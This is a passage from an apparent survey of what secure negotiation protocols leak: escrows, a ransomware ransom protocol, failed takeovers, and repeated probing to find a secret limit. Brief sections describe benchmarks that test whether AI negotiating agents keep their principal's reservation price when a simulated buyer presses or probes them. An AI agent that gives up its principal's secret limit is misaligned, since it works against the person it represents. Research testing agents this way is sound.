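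### Packages of terms

Most contracts settle delivery dates, quantities, warranties or other terms as well as price, so negotiators have more to hide. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) use three numbers to describe each party's private information when only two assets are under negotiation. The outcome can also reveal more. A contract with four terms and five options for each has 625 possible packages, so the agreed package can reveal at most 9.3 bits of private information.

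Much of this extra information is about how each side trades one issue against another. *A Secure and Fair Protocol that Addresses Weaknesses of the Nash Bargaining Solution* proposes a protocol that finds the Pareto front without revealing anyone's preferences, then selects a fair package from it. The Pareto front is the set of packages that nobody can improve for one side without making another side worse off.

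Suppose an employer and a job candidate use such a protocol and agree on a salary of 60,000 with 30 days' leave. The employer would have preferred 62,000 with 20 days. If the candidate had liked that package at least as much as the agreed one, the agreed one would not have been on the front. The employer can conclude that the extra ten days' leave are worth more than 2,000 a year to the candidate. It can make a similar deduction from every other package it would have preferred.

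Exact preferences are harder to recover. In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) ask what an observer can infer if the parties follow the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If each side values every extra unit of money equally, this is the same as the midpoint rule. Suppose two parties with such preferences divide 90, and the one who would get nothing without a deal takes 20. The other party could then have got 50 elsewhere. If the first party's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of its share, the same division means that the other could have got only 30. Chiappori and colleagues prove that, without some restriction on preferences, any efficient way of dividing the money is consistent with Nash bargaining. Observers can recover the preferences if, for example, they can see how the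 division varies with a circumstance of each party that affects only what that party would get without a deal.

A protocol can weaken these inferences by choosing among acceptable contracts at random. Frikken and Atallah propose a secure computation that first checks whether any contract satisfies both sides' constraints and reveals nothing more if none does. If several do, it picks one with equal probability. The chosen contract still gives evidence about each side's limits. Suppose price is the only term, and the protocol picks 70 from all the whole-number prices that the seller and a buyer with a limit of 90 would both accept. The buyer learns that the seller's limit is at most 70. If the buyer had considered limits of 70 and 1 equally likely, 70 is now over four times as likely, because the protocol would have had only 21 prices to choose from instead of 90.

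Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, show that if honesty must always be the best strategy and nobody subsidises the trade, any rule without randomness must use a posted price for a package. A third party fixes a basic package and its price, each side says how many it wants to trade, and they trade the smaller number. Suppose the package is a crate of parts at 70, the buyer wants ten and the seller offers six. The buyer learns that the seller's best quantity was exactly six, so a seventh crate would have cost the seller at least 70, while the seller learns only that the buyer wanted six or more.

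Revealing trade-offs can also make a good deal possible. In a talk on their research, *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, Sonnenschein, Jackson and colleagues (2018) describe a seller of four goods who offers either the first, second and third or the first, second and fourth for 75. Either deal would leave the seller a gain of 35. A buyer who knows this can work out that each package costs the seller 40 and that the third and fourth goods cost it the same, then choose the package it values more. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) use theory and laboratory experiments to show that negotiators can trade efficiently when they know the largest total gain available but not which package achieves it. In that setting, a seller can disclose which goods are cheap for it to supply without telling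 the buyer anything new about the total gain.

### A ransomware protocol

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that criminals who have encrypted an organisation's data can use to negotiate a ransom with their victim. The victim's limit is the smaller of the loss it still faces without the data and the most it can afford. The attacker's limit is the smallest ransom it would take. The two sides compute the ransom using a version of garbled circuits that detects cheating. The pricing rule contradicts the paper's claims that neither side has to disclose its valuation and that even a failed negotiation teaches the attacker nothing about the victim's.

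Call the victim's number V and the attacker's A. The parties agree beforehand on a fraction q, no greater than 1/2, which also determines a probability p = 1/(2(1 − q)). The circuit then simulates a short negotiation:

1. It offers the attacker qV with probability p, and otherwise offers V.
2. If the offer is at least A, that is the ransom.
3. If not, the circuit makes a counter-demand for the attacker, equal to A or to the offer divided by q, whichever is larger.
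4. If the counter-demand is more than V, there is no deal and the ransom is 0. Otherwise the victim pays it with probability q. The rest of the time the ransom is 0, but the rule still counts this as a deal, so the attacker is supposed to release the data for nothing.

The counter-demand can pass the test in step 4 only if the offer was qV and A is at most V, in which case the counter-demand is exactly V. The final ransom is therefore always V, qV or 0. The attacker's number affects which of these three amounts results but doesn't change the amounts themselves.

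An attacker who receives a ransom r knows that the victim's limit is either r or r/q. If q is 1/4, the limit is either the ransom or four times the ransom. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers often study their victims' public finances, which could be enough to show which of the two is the victim's limit.

If q is 1/2, the attacker may be able to work out the victim's limit without outside information. The probability p is then 1, so the circuit always begins by offering half of V. Suppose the victim's limit is $2 million, the attacker's is $300,000 and the ransom is $1 million. If the victim's limit had been $1 million, the first offer would have been $500,000, and the circuit would have accepted it on the attacker's behalf. The attacker can therefore conclude that the limit is $2 million. Any attacker who submits a number no higher than half the ransom can do the same. Submitting a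 low number does not reduce the attacker's average ransom as long as V covers its true minimum, because the expected ransom is half of V for every A up to V.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the victim's best strategy is to report its limit honestly. This makes the leak worse, because the figure the attacker recovers is then the victim's true maximum.

A ransom of 0 is also informative, because it can occur only if A is greater than qV. If q is 1/2, an attacker who submitted $300,000 learns that the victim's limit is below $600,000.

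The victim learns much less about the attacker. With q at 1/2, a ransom of half of V shows that the attacker's number was at most half of V, a ransom of V that it was between half of V and V, and a ransom of 0 that it was more than half of V. These three outcomes can reveal at most 1.58 bits on average. A ransom chosen without using V would reveal at most one bit about V, but the negotiation would fail if the ransom was more than the victim would pay or less than the attacker would take.

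## What a failed negotiation reveals

A failed negotiation usually reveals less than an agreed price. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer who submits 90 learns all 7 bits of the seller's limit from a deal, but only 1.75 bits from a failure. After a failure, however, the seller still has something to sell, and the buyer can use what it learned in its next offer.

A failed negotiation reveals more when failure was less likely. Suppose a party expected to fail with probability q, and the talks fail only when the limits don't meet. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each limit that is still possible by 1/q, and the party learns log₂(1/q) bits. A buyer who submitted 120 expected to fail only 1 time in 16, because only eight of the seller's 128 possible limits are above 120. If the talks fail, each of those eight becomes 16 times as likely, and the buyer learns 4 bits. A buyer who submitted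 8 expected to fail 15 times in 16. Failure rules out only 8 of the 128 limits, so this buyer learns just 0.09 bits.

A failed negotiation can reveal much more about one side's limit than the other's. If the buyer's limit is 120 and the seller's is 124, the buyer learns 4 bits about the seller's limit. The seller learns only that the buyer's limit is below 124, which rules out five values and provides 0.06 bits. The seller reveals more because few sellers would have refused 120, whereas most buyers would have refused 124. An outsider who knows neither limit can rule out only a limit of 1 for the seller, but should now think the seller's limit is 127 times as likely to be 128 as 2.

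### Why viable deals fail

In practice, viable deals also fall through. Suppose one in ten does so for some unrelated reason. For the buyer who submitted 120, there was a 6.3% chance that the seller's limit was above 120, and a 9.4% chance that the deal was viable but still fell through. After a failure, the buyer should therefore put the probability of a limit above 120 at only 40%, so it learns 0.7 bits instead of 4. The buyer who submitted 8 expected to fail anyway, so the possibility of an accident makes little difference, and it learns 0.06 bits instead of 0.09. A protocol could provide the same protection by refusing some viable deals at random.

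Bluffing is probably the most common reason for losing a viable deal. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium, where limits range from 0 to 1, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 0.9 fails to reach a deal. If both parties bid their true limits, the buyer learns that the seller's limit is above 0.9, which is 3.3 bits of information. If both shade their bids as in this equilibrium, the buyer learns only that the seller's limit is above 0.65, which is 1.5 bits, and it must know how much the seller shades to learn even that.

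The rules of a protocol can encourage bluffing. In *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, Gabuthy and Marchand (2004) ran a 40-round bargaining experiment on an automated system that settles a dispute when two sealed bids fall within a set range of each other. This rule led people to take aggressive positions. Rewarding honesty may not be enough to prevent this. In the experiment in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, people persistently shaded their bids even though an honest bid was the better strategy.

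How much a failed negotiation reveals also depends on when it fails. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over evidence during a stage called discovery, and many cases settle only after it. Gertner and Miller (1994), in *Settlement Escrows*, point out that a defendant may prefer to wait until then because a generous early offer would encourage the plaintiff to search harder for evidence. A failure in the first month is therefore weak evidence that the two sides' limits don't meet. The lawyer James Ring describes a system in which one side confidentially commits to a reasonable settlement at the outset. Ring, a principal of a company founded to provide such systems, argues that self-interest then obliges the other side to do the same before a fixed deadline. If he is right, a failure after the deadline would reveal much more than an early one.

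Some negotiations fail because the parties are mistaken about their alternatives. A plaintiff who expects to win $60,000 at trial and pay $10,000 in costs won't settle for less than $50,000. A defendant who expects to lose $30,000 and pay the same costs won't offer more than $40,000. No settlement falls within both limits, although at least one party must be wrong about what the court will award.

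*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues that deliberately produced such mistakes. Pairs of students read identical material from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. If a pair failed to agree, the award would be $30,560, a figure that a judge had already set but the students did not know. They had six five-minute rounds to settle, and each round without agreement added $5,000 in legal costs. Some students learned which side they were on before reading the material, and others only afterwards. Those who learned it first made more self-serving predictions of the award, took longer to settle and failed more often. Both sides had the same evidence, so a failure to settle could not reveal hidden evidence and showed, at most, that someone was too optimistic.

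*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports a similar result from a field experiment in Mexico's largest labour court. Giving the parties to ongoing cases personalised predictions of the outcome doubled the settlement rate, but only when the worker was present. The predictions did not change the facts of any case, so mistaken expectations must have been preventing some viable settlements. Informing lawyers in the worker's absence did not have the same effect, so an employer may learn more about the worker's lawyer than about the worker from a failed settlement.

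A party may also refuse a deal to influence people outside the negotiation. A company that expects many similar claims might turn down a cheap settlement to discourage future plaintiffs from suing. If the company counts this deterrence as a benefit, its limit really is lower than in an isolated case. The plaintiff still can't conclude from the refusal that the company has a strong defence.

### Settlement escrows

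Gertner and Miller proposed a way to reduce what a failed offer reveals in a lawsuit. Revealing information is a bigger problem there than in an ordinary sale because each party's limit depends on the other's private information. A plaintiff who offers to settle cheaply suggests that the case is weak, and a defendant who believes this will lower its own limit. By contrast, an employer who learns that a job candidate has no better offer does not find the candidate any less useful. Lawyers often avoid proposing a settlement first because they fear appearing weak.

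In a settlement escrow, each side may send a confidential offer to an agent such as the court clerk. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint. Otherwise the agent announces only that there is no settlement, and never discloses the offers or even whether anyone made one. The parties can then keep bargaining as usual, so they can immediately use anything they infer from the failure.

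Gertner and Miller analyse a case in which the plaintiff knows the true damages and the defendant knows only their range. Both know the defendant will lose at trial. Without an escrow, the plaintiff may first make a demand. If the defendant rejects it, each side pays some legal costs, and the defendant may make a final offer. If the plaintiff rejects that offer, the case goes to trial, where each side pays further, larger costs and the court awards the true damages. Suppose the damages are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, the first round costs each side $5,000, and a trial costs each side another $10,000.

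In the final round, a plaintiff will accept any offer that is no more than $10,000 below the damages, because a trial would cost that much. The defendant's best offer is $10,000 more than the lowest damages it still considers possible. If it has learned nothing, it offers $10,000, and plaintiffs with damages of up to $20,000 accept.

An open demand doesn't produce an early settlement, even though settling early would save both sides money. Suppose that every plaintiff with damages of up to $20,000 made the same early demand, and that those with larger claims stayed silent. The demand would show the defendant that the plaintiff had a weak case. The defendant could refuse, offer $10,000 in the next round and be sure that the plaintiff would accept. This would cost it $15,000 including legal costs, so it would never agree to a demand above $15,000. But a plaintiff with damages of $20,000 could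 get more by staying silent. The defendant would then assume that the damages were above $20,000 and offer $30,000, which would leave the plaintiff $25,000 after costs. No demand would be acceptable to both. Gertner and Miller prove that the same conflict arises at any cutoff, unless the range of possible damages is so narrow, compared with the legal costs, that every plaintiff settles at once.

An escrow removes the defendant's advantage from refusing. Suppose the defendant and all plaintiffs with damages up to $20,000 submit $25,000. If the defendant submitted nothing instead, it would hear "no settlement" whatever the plaintiff had done, so it could not identify plaintiffs with weak cases and make them a low offer. Its expected total cost would be $63,000, the same as if it had submitted $25,000. The escrow settles a fifth of cases immediately and reduces each side's expected legal costs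 from $13,000 to $10,000.

The secrecy is incomplete, however. If the defendant submits $25,000 and the escrow fails, the defendant can conclude that the damages are above $20,000. This is only 0.32 bits of information, but it raises the defendant's final offer from $10,000 to $30,000. The higher offer gives plaintiffs with weak cases a reason to hold out, so the escrow has to pay them as much as $25,000. A defendant who submitted nothing, or an amount no plaintiff would accept, learns nothing from the failure because the escrow was certain to fail.

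An escrow also helps when defendants have secrets of their own. Suppose some defendants know that they are likely to lose at trial and others know that they have a good defence. If a plaintiff with a weak case announced a demand openly, both kinds would learn that the case is weak. In an escrow, defendants with a good defence don't expect to settle and don't make reasonable offers, so they learn nothing about the plaintiff when the escrow fails. The plaintiff can therefore aim a demand at the defendants who are likely to lose without revealing the weakness to the others.

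The same rules allow other equilibria, including one in which neither side submits anything because each expects the other not to. In that case, a failure reveals nothing. In the numerical example, the highest damages that settle through the escrow can be anywhere from 0 to $20,000, depending on what each party expects the other to do. A real defendant would have to guess which equilibrium applied before drawing conclusions from a failure. The escrow's benefits are typically smaller when the first round of costs is at least as large as the cost of a trial, since some cases then settle early without an escrow.

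*Settlement escrows* (Babcock and Landeo, 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory, using Gertner and Miller's model of pretrial bargaining to examine how an escrow and uncertainty affected the timing and terms of settlements. When one side knew more than the other, significantly more pairs settled if they had an escrow, and their settlements were a higher percentage of the true damages. Both results support the theory that people make more reasonable offers when a failure won't expose them. But in her later survey, Landeo notes that this and similar experiments also showed signs that fairness and cognitive limitations affected people's choices. A refusal in an escrow may therefore mean that someone found the likely terms insulting.

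### Deleting everything but the refusal

The court clerk in an escrow sees two numbers and keeps them secret. In the NDAI scheme, which Stephenson and colleagues propose for selling inventions, the AI agents see the whole invention, and the enclave deletes it if they don't agree. In the paper's model, an invention has a value between 0 and 1 that only the inventor knows, and the inventor could earn some fraction of that value alone. The investor won't pay without seeing the invention, but after seeing it could use it without paying. Without protection, the inventor therefore discloses nothing and the investor doesn't invest.

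Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent can show the investor's agent everything. The two agents then split the gain from the deal equally. If the inventor could earn 40% of the invention's value on its own, the price is 70% of that value. An invention worth 0.5 then sells for 0.35. The inventor gets 0.15 more than it could have earned alone, and the investor makes a profit of 0.15.

Two safeguards limit the damage if an agent makes a mistake. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below an acceptance threshold, so the deal fails if the investor's agent offers too little by mistake. The investor also gives its agent a budget cap, which limits the overpayment if that agent offers too much. Stephenson and colleagues calculate an example in which the price is 60% of the value. Without a cap, the investor's expected profit falls to zero when the size of the errors reaches 0.4. With a cap, it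 stays positive until the size of the errors reaches 0.6.

The enclave cannot hide the lack of a deal from the investor, because the investor will notice that it has neither paid nor received an invention. In Bottazzi and Park's sketch of the program, a failed negotiation returns an empty result, which the investor can easily tell apart from a contract.

The investor also remembers the budget cap it set. Suppose the cap was 0.35 and the investor knows that the price would be 70% of the invention's value. Its agent could then afford only inventions worth up to 0.5. If the agents don't make mistakes, a failure shows that the invention is worth more than 0.5. This is one bit of information, and perhaps a reason for the investor to start its own research. Mistakes would hide most of this information. If half of all offers were accidentally too low, a failure would leave the investor only two-thirds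 sure that the invention is worth more than 0.5, having learned just 0.08 bits.

When a negotiation fails despite a very high cap, price is unlikely to have been the obstacle, so the investor may conclude that its agent saw little value in the invention. The enclave can make this harder to infer by not disclosing which agent walked away, but an investor that knows its own cap can often guess.

Stephenson and colleagues recognise that a small disclosure can be valuable. They point out that merely announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction during the Second World War would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. They use this example to argue against cryptographic proofs that an invention has a particular property. A failed negotiation under a tight cap reveals something much vaguer, but it can also encourage a rival to keep looking.

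A deal may also fail because the inventor's agent didn't trust the enclave and disclosed too little. In Bottazzi and Park's 2026 test, which collected 2,000 replies about ten inventions, a passing attestation had a small average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16 and GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. A failing attestation made all ten models disclose less, by 40% to 99%.

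An investor's agent that sees only a sixth of a good invention may reasonably turn it down, and the investor would then be wrong to conclude that the invention was poor. The test measured single replies, not completed negotiations, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. Bottazzi and Park also describe an earlier trial in which language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Players who could negotiate under NDAI rules exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than those who negotiated in the ordinary way. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had.

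### Failed takeovers

Little evidence exists on what real companies learn when confidential talks fail. But failed takeover bids are public, and share prices show how investors react to them. Malmendier, Opp and Saidi, in *Target revaluation after failed takeover attempts*, studied bids for US companies between 1980 and 2008. Their main sample contains 236 failed bids, of which 183 offered only cash or only the bidder's shares.

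Each takeover target's share price was measured from 25 trading days before the bid was announced and adjusted for movements in the market. The announcement raised the price by an average of about 25% for cash bids and 15% for share bids. When the bids failed, an average of 60 days later, the share prices of cash targets were still 15% above their original level, while those of share targets had fallen back to theirs. The difference between the two groups persisted over the following five years.

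Investors' expectations of another bid can't explain the difference between cash and share targets. After five years, 50% of the targets of failed bids had attracted a successful one, compared with 20% of similar companies, but this was equally true of cash and share targets. Nor did cash and share targets change their operations in consistently different ways. Malmendier and colleagues conclude that a cash bid most likely revealed that the market had undervalued the target. This is plausible, since paying in cash rather than shares lets the bidder keep the whole gain if the target turns out to be worth more than its price, instead of splitting it with the target's shareholders.

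In an influential 1983 study, Bradley, Desai and Kim had come to the opposite conclusion. They found that targets that received no further bid within five years fell back to their old value, and inferred that the initial rise had reflected only the hope of a later takeover. Malmendier and colleagues reply that studying only such companies biases the result, because investors always attach some value to the chance of a takeover, including at companies that do receive a later bid. They estimate that the bias reduced the measured value by about 9 percentage points.

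The reason a bid fails could affect the target's value. If a bidder withdraws after finding accounting fraud, for example, the share price will fall whatever the bid revealed. Malmendier and colleagues therefore sorted the failures into 12 categories by cause. Cash targets did better than share targets in every category except failures caused by market-wide shocks, although some of the groups were small. The categories include bids that regulators blocked, where the failure is less likely to reflect anything about the target.

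These results are only indirect evidence about secret limits. Investors saw the bidder's offer and planned method of payment, which a confidential protocol would have hidden. They also seem to have learned from the bid itself, before anyone knew that it would fail. And a share price measures what investors think a company is worth, while the target's limit is the lowest price its owners would accept. Owners who discover that their company is worth 15% more will probably demand more for it, but two companies with the same share price can have very different limits if, for instance, one has a founder who doesn't want to sell.

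## Finding a secret limit by repeated probing

A buyer who keeps running the protocol with different numbers may eventually find the seller's exact limit, because each yes-or-no answer can reveal another bit of information about it. A probe is a negotiation entered, or an input chosen, to learn the other party's limit. How much probes harm the seller depends on how many the buyer can make and whether a yes obliges the buyer to purchase.

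### Halving the range

Suppose the protocol announces only whether a deal is viable, neither side has to act on a yes, and the seller submits the same limit every time. The buyer first submits 64, then keeps submitting the middle of whichever half remains. If the seller's limit is 60, the buyer submits 64 (yes), 32 (no), 48 (no), 56 (no), 60 (yes), 58 (no) and 59 (no), which leaves only 60. Seven runs are always enough to find one of 128 values, but six are not, because six yes-or-no answers have only 64 possible combinations.

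This method, binary search, works because the buyer chooses each number after hearing the previous answer. If the buyer had to fix seven numbers in advance, the best choice would be 16, 32, 48 and so on up to 112. The answers would then show only which block of 16 contained the limit, giving 3 bits of information instead of 7. To be sure of finding the limit from a fixed list, the buyer would have to submit every number from 1 to 127. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, prove that a fixed list can match any adaptive strategy if it is at most *k* times as long, where *k* is the number of different inputs available. With unlimited runs, both methods reveal the same amount.

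A third party can also search for the limits. Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential*, study a broker who proposes one price to a buyer and a seller and sees only whether they trade, so a failure doesn't show who refused. Once the parties have traded, however, the broker can work out who refused a different price. If they traded at 64, a lower price fails because it is too low for the seller, and a higher one because it is too high for the buyer. The broker can then narrow down each limit separately by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Cosson and colleagues prove that a broker can keep the total value of the trades it spoils below a fixed amount, however many rounds it runs, even if the limits vary with the features of the goods.

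A counterpart gains from knowing a limit only if it acts on that knowledge. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, once the user's AI agent has disclosed the user's limit, the simulated counterpart offers exactly that limit and refuses to improve the offer. This counterpart is deliberately harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

### Software that chooses the probes

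Halving is an obvious attack on a simple comparison, but the most revealing inputs to a more complicated rule are harder to spot. McFIL, the software by Zinkus and colleagues that searches for such inputs, needs only a description of the rule as a circuit. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the outcomes that the rule can produce.
2. For each outcome, it estimates how many of the remaining possible secrets could lead to it. If no single input leaves all the outcomes possible, it sets aside those with the fewest secrets until one does.
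3. It looks for an input that matches each remaining outcome with as many possible secrets as it can, so that any of these outcomes will rule out a lot of them.
4. It runs the rule on that input, discards every secret that would have given a different result, and returns to step 2.

The search relies on a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Exact counting would take too long, so McFIL estimates the counts by sampling. It also plans only one run ahead, so it may miss the shortest sequence. Boreale and Pampaloni show how to find the best sequence for a fixed number of runs by backward induction. This means working out the best final input for everything the attacker might know by then, then the best input before that, and so on. They also show that the analysis becomes intractable for rules that have a short formula but accept an enormous number of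 inputs.

When Zinkus and colleagues gave McFIL a comparison of two 64-bit numbers, it found something close to binary search on its own. It needed 85 runs on average, compared with 64 for perfect halving, and took about three minutes. When the function was an average of two 8-bit numbers, it needed only two or three runs. One would have been enough without complications such as rounding, so rounding to a whole unit gives little protection against a counterpart who can try again.

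Two of the other tests were modelled on the Boston pay survey. In one, a participant learned from the rule whether the salary it had entered was below the new average. After about 22 runs, McFIL had recovered the upper half of the binary digits of another participant's salary, enough to show its range. In the other, the rule's output was limited to bands of a fixed width, and McFIL never narrowed the salary to less than one band.

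McFIL was less successful against the Danish sugar beet auction. When three buyers and three sellers colluded against one honest buyer and one honest seller, it found how much the honest pair would trade at very high and very low prices, but not at prices near where the market would probably settle. The number of colluders made a large difference. Three colluding buyers recovered all 14 bits of a single honest participant's order, while one dishonest buyer facing three honest participants recovered none of their 42 bits.

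If McFIL can't find an input that distinguishes between the remaining possible secrets, it reports that only guesswork is left. Zinkus and colleagues suggest treating this as probabilistic evidence that the rule is safe. Two negotiators could therefore test a proposed rule before agreeing to it, although McFIL becomes slow for rules with very many outcomes.

### When a yes commits the buyer

Now suppose the buyer names a price in each run, and both sides must trade at that price if the seller says yes. The buyer wants one unit, which is worth 128 to it, and the seller accepts any price that meets its limit. Halving is now expensive. If the buyer opens at 64 and the seller accepts, the seller's limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 64, so the buyer overpays by 31.5 on average. The buyer also no longer needs to search, because it has already bought the good.

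The buyer loses nothing if the seller refuses a low offer, so it can offer 1, then 2, then 3, and so on until the seller accepts at exactly its limit. This takes 64.5 runs on average, but the buyer never overpays.

If the buyer has fewer runs, its best plan is to raise its offer in equal steps. With three runs, it should offer 32, 64 and 96. Each offer has a 1 in 4 chance of being the one the seller accepts, for a profit of 96, 64 or 32, so the buyer expects to earn 48. If it instead kept halving the range above its last refused offer, it would offer 64, 96 and 112 and expect to earn 42. With seven runs, the buyer expects to earn 56 with equal steps and less than 43 with halving.

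When the parties trade repeatedly, each refusal loses the seller a sale. Paes Leme and Schneider (2018), in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, review the case of a seller who offers one unit in each of T rounds to a buyer whose limit never changes. If the seller asks slightly too little, it loses only the difference, but if it asks slightly too much, it loses the whole sale. As a result, if the seller halves the range of possible limits with each offer, its total loss grows in proportion to log T. If errors in both directions cost the same, they would shrink fast enough under halving to keep the total loss below a fixed amount.

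Kleinberg and Leighton found a better method. If prices range from 0 to 1 and the seller knows that the buyer's limit is between a and a + Δ, the seller asks for roughly a + Δ². If the buyer accepts, the seller has lost at most Δ, and it raises the price by another Δ². The range has room for about 1/Δ of these steps, so the seller loses no more than about one sale over all of them. If the buyer refuses, the seller loses one sale but has narrowed the range from Δ to Δ². Five refusals narrow a range of 1/2 to less than a millionth, whereas halving would take 19 steps. The total loss grows only as log log T, and Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

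A buyer who orders the same component every month can reverse this method, starting from a price the seller has already accepted and lowering it slightly with each order. This is the best way to probe the seller's limit when the buyer needs a steady supply, whereas gradually raising a low offer is best when the buyer needs only one unit.

### Where extra runs come from

Ah-Fat and Huth measure the leakage from a single run. They argue that the repeated queries that concern database designers would be unrealistic in many uses of secure computation, such as auctions and electronic voting. That is reasonable for a one-time auction, but Zinkus and colleagues point out that some protocols are meant to run many times on the same inputs, and that others allow repeated runs by accident because a server doesn't check who is asking or an honest party doesn't realise that several counterparts are working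 together.

For example, customers of the travel website Priceline named a price for a hotel room or a flight, and Priceline compared it with a secret minimum. A customer whose bid failed could not immediately bid again for the same thing. Fay (2004), in *Partial-Repeat-Bidding in the Name-Your-Own-Price Channel*, notes that sophisticated customers got around this by disguising their identity or manipulating the bidding procedure. According to University of Florida's *Researcher* (2004), an announcement of Fay's work, some customers changed their request so that it looked like a new itinerary but did not affect what they could receive. A separate website published successful bids, so newcomers could start from what others had learned.

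Such sharing is a form of collusion, even if the people involved never meet. *The Impact of Information Diffusion on Bidding Behavior in Secret Reserve Price Auctions* observes that bidders facing a secret minimum have strong incentives to learn about it from friends and online communities. Colluders learn most if they take turns. Seven buyers who probe one after another can find any of the 128 limits, but if they all submit their numbers at once, they learn at most the 3 bits that a fixed list reveals.

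An operator who can't read an enclave's memory may still be able to copy its encrypted saved state, let a negotiation finish, and then restore the copy. Unless something outside the operator's control keeps count, the program has no record of the first attempt and will negotiate again with the same limit. When two parties instead run a secure computation interactively, each party's own computer takes part in every run and can count the runs.

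An AI agent that talks directly to the counterpart can also give several answers within one negotiation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests whether agents stay loyal to the people they represent, includes an agent selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000. The agent must not reveal that the owner would accept $12,000. The simulated buyer opens by asking for the lowest acceptable price and keeps pressing over several turns. The owner has also told the agent to end the conversation if the buyer offers less than $11,500, so the agent can accept an offer, refuse it but keep talking, or leave. A buyer who can return under another name could find the $11,500 threshold by seeing which offers make the agent leave, and would then know that the owner's limit was probably not far above it.

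### The most that k runs can reveal

If each run has m possible outcomes, k runs leak at most k × log₂(m) bits on average, even if the counterpart chooses each input after seeing all the earlier outcomes. To prove this, first suppose that the counterpart follows a fixed plan, in which its first input is fixed and each later input depends only on the earlier outcomes. The whole series then works like one negotiation whose outcome is a list of k results. There are at most mᵏ such lists, so the series leaks at most log₂(mᵏ) = k × log₂(m) bits. If the counterpart also flips coins to choose its inputs, the bound holds for every possible result of the flips, so it holds on average too.

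Observing k runs with m possible outcomes each can multiply the chance of guessing the seller's limit by at most mᵏ, the number of possible sequences of outcomes. Three yes-or-no runs can therefore multiply it by at most 8, from 1 in 128 to 1 in 16, and halving the remaining range with each run achieves this.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this argument to protect scientists who test many hypotheses on the same data from being misled by chance patterns. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ sets of answers the scientist could have received, even if each question depended on earlier answers. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves a related result for maximal leakage, a worst-case measure that also covers partly random answers. If every step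 has bounded leakage, so does the whole sequence, even when each result determines the next step.

Dwork and colleagues also point out that a series of answers reveals less if nearly all of them are the same. This applies to a buyer who needs one unit and must buy if the seller accepts, because the seller's answers are refusals followed by at most one acceptance. With k offers, the seller may accept any one of them or none, so there are only k + 1 possible results instead of 2ᵏ. The table compares the two situations, using the rising offers that earn the buyer the most.

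| Runs | Free checks: most bits revealed | Free checks: best chance of naming the limit | Binding offers: bits revealed | Binding offers: buyer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 64 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 16 | 2 | 48 |
| 7 | 7 | Certain | 3 | 56 |
| 127 | 7 | Certain | 7 | 63.5 |

### Caps, deposits, identity checks and locked inputs

A cap on attempts limits k directly, but even a low cap can let a buyer learn too much. After three free checks, the seller's limit could be any of 16 adjacent values. The buyer has only a 1 in 16 chance of naming it exactly, but a guess in the middle will be wrong by at most 8, which is accurate enough for most bargaining. If checks are free, a cap of one is much safer.

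A cap on the number of bids may not hurt the buyer. Priceline made customers wait before repeating a failed bid: 24 hours for a hotel, three days for a rental car and seven days for a flight. This limited how many bids they could make before the trip. *Essays on Dynamic Sales Mechanisms* (Chen, 2009) analyses a buyer who bids to several sellers with secret costs. If the buyer has many chances to bid, sellers can wait for a higher offer, and the buyer may barely raise its bid until the last moment. With fewer chances, the buyer bids more seriously from the start. In an example with two sellers whose costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a buyer who values the good at 1, a single bid earns the buyer 0.385 on average, compared with 0.333 from an auction in which the sellers compete and the buyer sets no maximum price.

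A cap on bids that only some customers can evade may be worse for the seller than no cap. In Fay's model, a company like Priceline earns the same expected profit whether every customer gets one bid or every customer can keep bidding, as long as it sets its secret minimum to suit the rule. His example is a minimum of $60 with single bids and $80 with repeated bids. If some customers rebid and others don't, no single minimum suits both groups, and profit falls. A company that can't stop the evasion may do better by encouraging more customers to rebid.

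Identity checks make it harder for one buyer to evade a cap by posing as several, but real buyers can still share what they learn. The k in the bound has to count every run by anyone in the group, so if five buyers collude and each gets three runs, k is 15.

Charging a fee for each run can make probing unprofitable, though it doesn't change the bound. Suppose a buyer values the good at 128 and can make up to seven non-binding checks before one binding offer. One well-chosen check raises its expected profit from 32 to 42.7, a second raises it to 51.2, a third to 56.9, and all seven to 63.5. A fee of 11 would deter any probing, but at a fee of 5 about three checks would still be worth buying. An honest buyer would have to pay the fee too, and 11 is a third of the profit it could expect without probing.

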